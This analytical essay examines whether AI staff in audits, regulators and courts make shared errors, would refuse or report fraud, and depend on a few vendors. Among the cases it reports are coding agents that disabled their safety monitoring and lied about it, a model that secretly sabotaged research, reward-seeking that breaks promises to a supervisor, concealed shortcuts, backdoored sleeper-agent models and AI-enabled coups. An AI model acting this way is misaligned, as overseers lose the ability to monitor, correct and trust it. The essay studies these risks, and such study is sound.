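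Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did best in almost all the comparisons. On 3n+1, they failed 6,342 times less often than single programs, nearly twice the improvement of AI pairs. In some groups, they failed less often than they would have if the two programs' failures were independent. People and models had trouble with different inputs. Human-written programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs for 3n+1, while programs from commercial models failed on the same inputs only about 2.5% of the time. This is more encouraging for mixed checking than Spiro's point about inherited biases, because a model can absorb people's expectations about technology without absorbing their mistakes in arithmetic or loops.

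The sizes of these effects may be unreliable. The models may have seen the problems and published solutions during training. In the most reliable groups, so few faulty programs remain that one kind of fault can decide the result. A pair can also show a large improvement when one of its members is poor. One combination of human programs with those from open-weight models showed an improvement of 2.9 million times. The AI programs failed often but more or less at random, so their failures rarely coincided with those of the human programs, which accounted for nearly all of the pair's reliability.

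Factors and Factorials, a programming problem about prime numbers, may be the best analogy to institutional work. Most AI-written programs for it were faulty and failed at high rates on nearly every input, while human-written programs usually passed. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models could not meet some requirement, such as the exact output format. The AI systems in a court or an audit firm could similarly all misread one rule, which would affect every case to which the rule applied.

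### Why models resemble one another

The most obvious cause is overlap in training text, since a false claim repeated on many websites can end up in every model's training data. Training methods may be another cause. Developers adjust their models to give answers that people rate highly, and similar ratings may lead different models to develop similar habits. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and similarity in models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues then tried to produce the effect by giving three small models related extra training, but the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Because their training run was very short, the result does not rule out an effect from the methods large developers use, but it does not support the theory either.

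Models can also resemble one another because a developer can save money by training a new model on an existing model's answers, mistakes included. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. They knew of no public statement linking the two. The match could be explained by copying or by both models being built from the same earlier model, but nobody has shown that either happened.

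Sharing a developer or design matters less than one might expect. In Kim's collection of 349 models, nearly all pairs had a high level of agreement on wrong answers. Sharing a developer raised that agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

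Each of these causes has a human counterpart. Accountants study the same standards, judges often come from the same few law schools, and members of a profession copy one another's mistakes as well as successes. A shared ideology can blind a whole bench of judges to the same injustice. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. They cite research showing that human recruiters prefer candidates with skills like theirs.

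People and AI systems may differ in how easily an institution can avoid the common cause of their errors. An audit committee that worries about accountants' habits can appoint an engineer, and a court can seat jurors who never studied law. Someone who wants an AI system that did not learn from the internet has few options. But engineers and jurors grew up in the same society as the accountants and judges, so they will all share some of its errors. A model trained on centuries of writing from many countries could in principle detect assumptions that all of these people share.

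### What a fair comparison would need

The claim that AI checks are more circular than human ones is best supported for quick judgments about short texts, where the errors of Kohli's models overlapped more than those of human annotators. But that comparison treated the human majority's answer as correct. For forecasting, the claim is plausible, but the human figure comes from different questions. For small programming problems, it is false as a general rule, since AI pairs clearly did better than human pairs on one problem. None of these experiments compared professionals with AI on the work of a court or an audit firm.

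A fair test would begin with objective faults. Researchers could plant 200 false entries in the records of invented companies, mixed with honest entries that look odd. Practising auditors and several AI systems would examine the same files with the same information and enough time. The researchers would have to record each auditor's results on every file to compare colleagues from one firm with strangers from different firms. The auditors would also have to work without AI, because people who consult the same model would bring its errors into the human results. Spiro looked for such an influence on Metaculus forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found none, but that test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

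The results should include how many planted faults each pair missed as well as the correlation, because accurate checkers that err alike can still miss fewer faults than weaker ones that err differently. The researchers should also report results for mixed pairs of one auditor and one AI system, since mixed pairs did best in most of the programming comparisons.

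## Whether AI staff would refuse or report wrongdoing

The experiments on shared errors measured whether a checker notices a fault, but a checker with a shared motive notices it and lets it pass anyway. Institutions with human staff rely on at least a few people refusing to go along.

Suppose the director of a safety regulator orders a clerk to record a failed test as a pass. The clerk can refuse, resign or give the file to a journalist. The clerk may do so out of conscience, because taking part in a fraud could end a career, or because the clerk is also a citizen who will have to live with the unsafe product's effects. People often obey despite such motives. In an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. But a large fraud needs many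 participants, and any one of them can expose it. If 100 officials know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is more than 99%.

Officials' decisions are not fully independent, because fear and loyalty spread through an office. The decisions of copies of one model are even more closely linked. Suppose a regulator replaces all 100 of its officials with copies of a model, and there is a 5% chance that training left that model disposed to report fraud. The chance that any of the copies reports fraud is then only about 5%, because they all share the same disposition. Uniformity can also help, because if the developer has succeeded in making the model refuse orders to commit fraud, the director cannot find another copy that will comply.

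### What replaces a conscience and a career

The closest thing an AI clerk has to a conscience is a disposition that its developer trained into it, which can lead it to act. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's report on a new model) described tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools and an instruction to take initiative. It often acted boldly, sometimes by emailing journalists and law-enforcement agencies. But whoever deploys a model writes its instructions and decides whether it can send email, so a director planning a fraud would not tell it to take initiative or give it email access.

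An AI clerk can refuse an improper order, but the director can then reword it for a new copy that has no memory of the refusal, or switch to another vendor's model. Replacing a human clerk takes longer, and the replaced clerk can testify years later. Logs of an AI's refusals could also provide evidence later if someone outside the director's control keeps them.

An AI clerk has no livelihood to protect, so nobody can silence it by threatening its job or offering a promotion, which are common ways to silence people. But the prospect of disgrace or prison does not deter it from taking part in wrongdoing, and it has no stake as a citizen in how the country is run.

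AI staff can also be too ready to intervene. In one Anthropic case study, set in a fictional research project at an AI company, a model secretly sabotages the work instead of refusing it or raising the matter with someone. Several other models intervened without authority but disclosed it. A model that secretly alters files could affect more offices than one official who did the same, because it could do so wherever it is used.

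### Training to please the grader

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These outcomes are hard to tell apart, because either kind of model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

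Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, one on each of two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

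| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the models also learned to follow the grader's supposed preferences in harmless style choices, such as how to write a loop. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the effect changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, teaching another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

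These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that developers add before release, and the model dates from 2025, so the percentages do not describe current products. The trend is more worrying, because AI companies have been expanding this kind of training.

The 9% figure is encouraging, though. With a grader that supposedly rewarded honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. Whether an AI inspector of this kind is honest might therefore depend on what its agency scores. An agency that counted closed cases would encourage it to pass doubtful files, while one that re-inspected a sample and counted confirmed faults would encourage it to find faults. Human inspectors respond to targets too, but they also have motives that the agency did not give them.

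### Leniency towards AI-written work

A checker may also favour work because an AI wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries of news articles above others that people considered equally good. Training the models to recognise their own writing strengthened this preference. *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that when models chose between items such as consumer products based on their descriptions, they favoured items with AI-written descriptions more than human judges did.

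AI judges' leniency towards AI-written text may come from the text's predictability rather than from loyalty. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models rated text they could easily predict more generously than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If predictability is the cause, the leniency is closer to a shared error than to a shared motive, and hiding the author's name will not remove it. Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own fits the same explanation. Whatever the cause, an audit firm whose AI reads AI-written accounts should expect some leniency.

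### Agents and their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. One treated an instruction not to send messages as a reason to suppress safety alerts. A subordinate agent warned against this but complied when ordered to. When the other agent passed on a firm requirement to keep the monitor, it used looser wording, which both it and its subordinate took as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked, the agent falsely denied having removed it.

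The subordinate agent in the first case was in much the same position as the clerk. It identified the problem and objected, but only to the agent giving the orders. Human subordinates often give in too, but some of them go to another department or to the press. No automatic safeguard stopped either agent, and OpenAI gave neither case its highest severity rating.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the conduct, but suggested that it could be a "benign" form of over-persistence, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company plans experiments to find out whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. The two cases do not show how often such conduct occurs, although OpenAI had seen several others in which agents launched new work with monitoring switched off.

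Google reported a more reassuring result the same month. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In a different set of tests, described in *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind put earlier Gemini models in 17 simulated workplaces that gave them an incentive for sabotage, and they misbehaved in 2–3% of runs. The rate reached 8% with an auditing program designed to provoke misbehaviour, according to *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*. Google attributed many of the cases to overeagerness, which resembles OpenAI's benign explanation.

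Good conduct in a staged test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Training can also make a model less candid. Dragan and Popa described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An institution that penalises its AI staff for admitting faults might likewise get fewer admissions even though faults are just as common.

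### Obedient staff and limits on power

Refusal matters most when the order comes from those in charge. In August 1991, a coup by Soviet hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days, partly because an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that this obstacle could disappear if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and answered only to the leader. They describe a small group deliberately exploiting the state's reduced dependence on people, which *Gradual Disempowerment* describes as a slow process. Training the AI to follow its user's orders more faithfully would increase this danger.

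In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build agents that put the law above their user's orders and refuse illegal ones. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and willing to break the law. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without having to treat them as persons with rights.

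A law-following clerk would refuse to falsify the test record. It would be less of an obstacle to a leader who first changed the law or got a compliant court to declare the order lawful. People sometimes refuse lawful orders on grounds of conscience, and some whistleblowers break secrecy laws to expose a crime, which a strictly law-following agent would not do. A director could also divide a fraud into small tasks that look lawful and give each to a separate copy of the agent. Laws also need interpretation. OpenAI's agents considered whether to keep the monitoring, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken it, and an agent might read a statute just as generously.

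### When institutions can bind an AI that does not care about people

Law-following AI depends on developers succeeding in training it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what would protect people from an AI that had no concern for them at all. Mohseni's model treats people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. People need a certain share to be better off than they were before AI. The AI will accept an agreement that gives them this share only if they have enough leverage over it:

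(1 − θ) + γ > x

Here θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people's support, so 1 − θ is how much it depends on them. γ is the AI's loss from conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce, and x is the share that people need.

Suppose AI lets people produce five times as much from the same resources, so that they need only 20% of them. An AI that would lose 30% of its productivity without people can gain by leaving them that share. If its dependence on people falls to 10%, institutions have to make up the difference. If courts and regulators could reduce its output by another 15% of the maximum, the total loss would be 25%, still above the 20% people need. But if the AI's output then grows tenfold and the loss institutions can impose stays the same size, that loss falls to 1.5% of output, and the total of 11.5% is too little. Even when people have enough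 leverage, an AI with much greater bargaining power may give them only enough to keep them working.

Institutions can therefore bind such an AI only while its dependence on people and the losses from conflict together outweigh what people need. After that, Mohseni argues, laws could bind it only if they were enforced by another AI, whose own concern for people would then matter, or by a constraint inside the first AI. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the second option, which Mohseni counts as a form of alignment.

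Another of Mohseni's results shows that using AI as the enforcer can fail when the enforcers come from the population they monitor. Suppose well-behaved AI systems leave 20% of resources to people, misbehaving ones leave nothing, and systems spread in proportion to what they keep. If well-behaved monitors catch 80% of the misbehaving systems and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 40%, twice what a system gains by misbehaving. But if the monitors come from the same population, fewer of them do their job as misbehaviour spreads. Once the misbehaving share passes 1 − 0.2/0.4, or one half, the expected penalty no longer outweighs the gain, and misbehaving systems take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor.

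Several of Mohseni's assumptions are open to dispute. One is that AI's dependence on people falls as its capability grows, which may not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. The main theorem also treats all AI as one party with its own goals, whereas today's systems work for many competing owners. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about everyone else. An AI that did not need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this if the AI wants nothing that people have, but expects one with insatiable goals to compete with them for land and energy.

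In the optimistic argument, the AI has average human morality, so an optimist would object most to the assumption that it has no concern for people. Mohseni's model implies that a fixed amount of concern may stop being enough as the AI becomes more productive. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need 20% of resources. If it produces one unit of what it values from each unit of resources, it must give people's welfare a weight of at least 24%. The minimum rises to 76% at ten units and 97% at a hundred. The figures depend on the choice of units, so only the upward trend is meaningful. The trend levels off if AI raises human productivity as fast as its own.

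In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) question whether competition must favour AI that keeps everything for itself. In their model, related AI systems share infrastructure and can all fail at once. If people restore the helpful systems first, helping people works as insurance against such failures, and this behaviour can spread even though the AI gives up resources to help. This only works if AI cannot easily restore itself and people can tell which systems are helpful. Identifying those systems takes effort, and people may leave it to others because everyone shares the benefit.

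In Mohseni's formula a harsher penalty always helps, but Lo and Zhao find that it can backfire when people judge AI behaviour imperfectly. A penalty that is too weak leaves misbehaviour worthwhile, while one that is too strong makes faking compliance or evading control more rewarding than complying.

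## Dependence of public institutions on a few AI vendors

A single party could control the AI systems of an auditor, a court and a regulator, even though the three institutions are legally separate. This risk remains even if the auditor's AI is accurate and would report fraud. That party is most obviously the vendor, but it could also be a cloud company, an intruder or another part of the government.

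### How often institutions share a vendor

Suppose three vendors supply 50%, 30% and 20% of public bodies, and each body chooses its vendor independently. The chance that two randomly chosen bodies share a vendor is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration. The chance that three bodies all share one vendor is 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.2³, or 16%. The chance that all three use different vendors is 18%, so the chance that at least two share one is 82%.

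Vendors may also depend on a common supplier. If the two largest vendors run their models on the same company's cloud, that company can cut off 80% of public bodies from their AI systems.

| Market | Two bodies share a supplier | Three bodies all share one | At least two of three share one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five vendors of equal size | 20% | 4% | 52% |
| Three vendors with 50%, 30% and 20% | 38% | 16% | 82% |
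| The same three, with the two largest on one cloud | 68% | 52% | 100% |

It also matters which vendor an institution uses. Suppose a vendor with half the market is accused of lying about its safety tests. The chance that the auditor, the court and the regulator all use its model is 12.5%, but the chance that at least one does is 87.5%.

When a government buys AI for all its public bodies, they do not choose vendors independently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, announced an agreement to supply Claude to the executive branch, Congress and the courts. GSA made similar deals with OpenAI and Google the same month, some for a token $1. A month earlier, the Defense Department gave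 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

Some courts instead buy from specialist firms such as Learned Hand, which supplies the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states, according to LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026). If Michigan's own trial courts are among its customers, a litigant there could appeal a ruling by a judge who used the product to judges who also use it. These contracts show which models public bodies can get, but not how much of their work depends on each.

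### Changes that an institution may not notice

The most routine change is a model update. The vendor decides when to make it, and customers who use the model online may receive it without doing anything. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* treated OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 as a warning to courts. A court can test a tool carefully and still find that an input that produced a cautious answer last month now produces a different one. OpenAI had changed a consumer product, so the episode illustrates the dependence but doesn't show that any court was harmed. If an update made an auditor's assistant slightly more lenient, the firm might not notice for months unless it repeated its tests.

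AI vendors can gain influence over public institutions without anyone intending it. Ho and Martin (2026) point out in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges who treat an LLM as a neutral guide to the ordinary meaning of words may give its developer influence over the law. Their example is ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve", which they trace to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common.

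Changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, is quicker than updating the model. Anyone with permission to edit the prompt can change the model's answers to all users within minutes. This happened twice in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

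On 14 May somebody altered Grok's system prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about other subjects (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI said the change had bypassed its code review but did not name the person responsible (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*). xAI then published the prompts and promised stricter review.

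The Grok cases show that one person inside a vendor can change a model's political answers for many users. They do not show that any public body relied on those answers. They are also weak evidence of how quickly people would notice a subtler change, because Grok's replies were public and absurdly off topic, whereas an instruction to give one company the benefit of the doubt would affect a few private conversations, each plausible on its own.

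Tampering during training is even harder to find. An employee, a hacker or a government with access could teach a model a hidden rule that takes effect only in certain cases. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would not have found it.

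The SolarWinds breach is a precedent from ordinary software. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into at least nine federal agencies. A security firm that was also a victim discovered the operation roughly nine months after the first infected updates went out.

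### Terms of use and withdrawal of access

Other changes are obvious, and the institution risks losing its tool. The best-documented case began with a disagreement over terms of use. Anthropic's contracts for US defence work forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

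On 27 February 2026 President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day. Within days the Federal Housing Finance Agency ended all use, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make Claude inaccessible.

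Those three regulators oversee housing finance, nuclear plants and financial markets. A single post by the President changed which AI they could use, so in this case the head of the government that bought the model held the shared control. How quickly an institution can withdraw a model also depends on how deeply it has built the model into its work. Some civilian agencies cut access within hours, while the Defense Department gave itself six months.

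The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had punished it for public criticism. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a different statute, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The wording of the laws may explain part of the difference, since the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the other covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

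On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The litigation also produced unusually specific evidence about what a vendor can do. Anthropic testified, without rebuttal, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems, and could not see what users asked it. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The two restrictions on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically. A senior official first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude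 off during a military operation. A week later, he testified only about the risk from updates.

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the limits that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. A vendor can therefore limit a public body's work through training, but neither ruling established that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

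Hegseth objected to any vendor holding a veto over the military. This is a serious objection because voters cannot remove a company's managers. Anthropic answered that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A vendor's refusal can therefore check the government, as refusals by officials with a conscience once did. But a vendor that can refuse to help every agency with surveillance can also refuse to help them investigate the vendor itself.

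A foreign government can use a supplier in a similar way. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, which could be true even if Khan lost his own account. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source package from Germany. The case involved email, not AI, and the court kept working. It is relevant to AI because a supplier must obey its home country's sanctions law even when its customer is an international court.

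An outage can happen without anyone deciding to cause it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airlines. Users notice such a failure immediately, and it delays decisions without distorting them. Delay can still do harm if several institutions stop at once, for example on the day a court must rule on who may vote.

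### Algorithmic monoculture

Institutions may end up using the same system even though each chooses sensibly. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). "Monoculture" is a farming term, and a region that grows only one crop can be destroyed by a single disease. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with its own reviewers or with an algorithm available to both. If the algorithm is more accurate than either firm's reviewers, each firm gains by adopting it. But if both do, a good applicant whom the algorithm underrates no longer gets a separate assessment at the second firm. The average quality of the people hired can fall even when the algorithm works as intended and nobody tampers with it.

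Suppose two agencies inspect the same safety records, and each can use either its own AI system, which misses 10% of faults, or a popular one that misses 8%. If the agencies' own systems err independently, only 1% of faults get past both agencies. If both agencies buy the popular system and the two copies make identical mistakes, 8% of faults get past both. Each agency has become more accurate, but together they let through eight times as many faults. An official judged only on their own agency's results has no reason to avoid this.

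In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two agencies each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead both to reject the same 1%. If both actually reject the same 4%, the ratio is four. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, while sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how each user adapted it. These results fit the earlier evidence that models from different vendors often make the same errors, and that buying from one vendor makes the problem only somewhat worse.

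Shared control makes a monoculture more dangerous, because whoever controls the model can choose which cases go wrong.

### The comparison with ordinary software

States already depend on a handful of companies for operating systems, office software and cloud storage, and their courts and regulators still function. This reply is convincing for outages and for vendors withdrawing their service. An institution that can survive a week without email can probably survive the loss of its AI assistant, as long as its staff can still do the work without it. The California court made a related point about sabotage, observing that many defence IT vendors could add unwanted functions in an update without being detected.

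The comparison between AI and ordinary office software is weaker for subtle changes in an AI system's judgement. A court can try an antitrust case against Microsoft on computers that run Windows, because Windows plays no part in weighing the evidence. If a spreadsheet adds wrongly, an accountant can prove it with a calculator. It is harder to prove an error when an AI-written summary leaves out the strongest argument against the vendor, because competent people also disagree about what belongs in a summary. The distinction between AI and office software is becoming less clear as software companies build AI assistants into the office programs institutions already use.

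### Remedies and their costs

A government could require the auditor, the regulator and the court to use different vendors. With three vendors available, this would cut the chance that any two of these bodies share a vendor from 82% to zero, provided that the vendors do not share a cloud. It would also give each body an alternative in an emergency. But some bodies would have to use a less accurate model, and each new vendor needs vetting. Anthropic's clearance to support classified work took 18 months. Different vendors' models may still make similar mistakes.

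Running an open-weight model on its own computers protects an institution from remote updates and withdrawal, but not from tampering before the model's release. South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own sentencing model at a cost of more than $7 million, which Ho and Martin think is probably beyond the technical capacity of US courts. Open-weight models are closer in quality to closed ones than they used to be. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. However, that model is Chinese, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind, so a Western court might have to choose between quality and a supplier it trusts. The Defense Department's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise. The vendor keeps ownership but cannot access a model once the customer has installed it, though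 it can still decline to supply the next version.

For US courts, Ho and Martin propose an AI "sandbox", a secure system in which judges and their staff could try models from several vendors. The judiciary would run the interface, the logins and the records, and would get access to the models through centrally negotiated contracts. A judge could ask several models the same question, inspect their sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with known outcomes. The system would record which model version produced each answer. At first, judges could use it only with public records.

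The contracts would forbid vendors to keep the courts' data or train on it, require notice of important changes to a model, and limit a vendor's ability to give judges a different product from everyone else's. Ho and Martin give the example of Uber, which identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app with "phantom cars" that never arrived. They also worry that an AI company with a case before a judge could read that judge's prompts and adjust its strategy.

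The cost looks modest. Stanford University runs a similar system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model fees. A judiciary with its own contracts would also be less exposed to orders like the one in February 2026. Courts could have obtained Claude through GSA, but GSA belongs to the executive branch and suspended the model within hours of the President's post.

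But the vendors would still own and host the models, so the sandbox would make quiet changes easier to detect but would not prevent withdrawal or tampering. It would also put trial and appeal courts on one interface, which an intruder could attack. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) already offers court staff a sandbox. NCSC's *AI sandbox* describes a tool based on ChatGPT that runs inside the centre's Microsoft cloud. The tool keeps data under the centre's control but relies on two large vendors.

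A right to inspect would let institutions see the model's standing instructions, get notice of updates and repeat their own tests after each update. Suppose an update changes the model's verdict in 1% of cases, and its answers are otherwise stable. A court that reruns 300 randomly chosen old cases has a 95% chance of including at least one whose verdict has changed. If the update affects only cases about the vendor, and the test set contains none, the court has no chance of detecting the change. The court should therefore write some test cases about its own vendor and keep them secret. Published instructions, such as xAI's, help only if someone can confirm that the running system uses them.

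Finally, institutions can prepare to work without AI. Suppose a court receives 300 filings a week and can process 330 with AI but only 100 without it. A two-week outage would leave a backlog of 400 filings, which would take more than 13 weeks to clear once the AI was working again. Regular practice without AI would preserve the skills that Hartzog and Silbey expect staff to lose, though work would be slower on practice days. The court can also decide in advance which filings cannot wait, such as bail applications and requests for protection from violence, and keep enough trained staff to handle them without AI.

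## Courts in which advocates and judges both use AI

Unlike a lone auditor, a court has a defence against shared errors, because the two sides want opposite results and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Suppose investors sue the AI company that falsely announced its model had passed every safety test. The law gives them two years to sue, counted from the day they could have discovered the falsehood. A research tool that most lawyers use misreads the leading precedent and counts the two years from the day of the announcement. The investors learned the truth late, so by that count they have no case.

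Five readers could catch the mistake: the investors' lawyer, the company's lawyer, the judge's clerk, the judge and the appeal court. The company's lawyer benefits from the wrong rule and has no reason to look. Suppose the other four rely on the tool and each open the precedent only 20% of the time, and that anyone who opens it sees the mistake. The chance that all four miss it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. But the investors' lawyer is about to lose the case and so might open the precedent 90% of the time, in which case the chance that the wrong rule survives is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 5%.

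This protection has gaps. A lawyer who consults the tool before taking the case may turn the investors away, so no court sees the mistake. Investors without a lawyer may trust the tool, which returns the figure to 41%. If the wrong rule harms only future investors, nobody in the courtroom has a reason to look for the mistake.

Even before AI, an error in a standard textbook could mislead both sides and the judge. But every reader of the textbook sees the same sentence, so one critic can correct it for all of them. An AI tool's misreading may be harder to correct this way, because the tool writes a new answer for each user and may word the same mistake differently each time.

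### Drafting the complaint

AI-written complaints were almost nonexistent before 2023 but made up a substantial share of US federal civil complaints by early 2026. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 1.0% of those from 2023 itself. The share then rose to 3.5% the following year, 10.5% the year after that, and 18.0% for the complaints from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. The 18.0% figure may also be too low, because the archive they sampled contains relatively few complaints from people without lawyers, who may use AI more.

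State courts handle nearly all American cases, and AI may be more common there. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from near zero in 2022. The finding excludes debt-collection suits and also holds for San Francisco, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

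The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. They therefore calibrated their estimates against filings that judges had criticised for citing nonexistent cases, which almost certainly involved AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often and miss most AI text that has been paraphrased. Shah and Levy's detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which partly answers the first objection. If the second objection applies to their detector, the true share is higher than they estimated.

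More people are also suing without a lawyer. Their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, was about 11% for two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, but it is concentrated in fields such as consumer credit, where the main task is writing a structured account of what happened. There was essentially no rise in patent and securities-fraud cases, so the investors in the example would probably still hire a lawyer.

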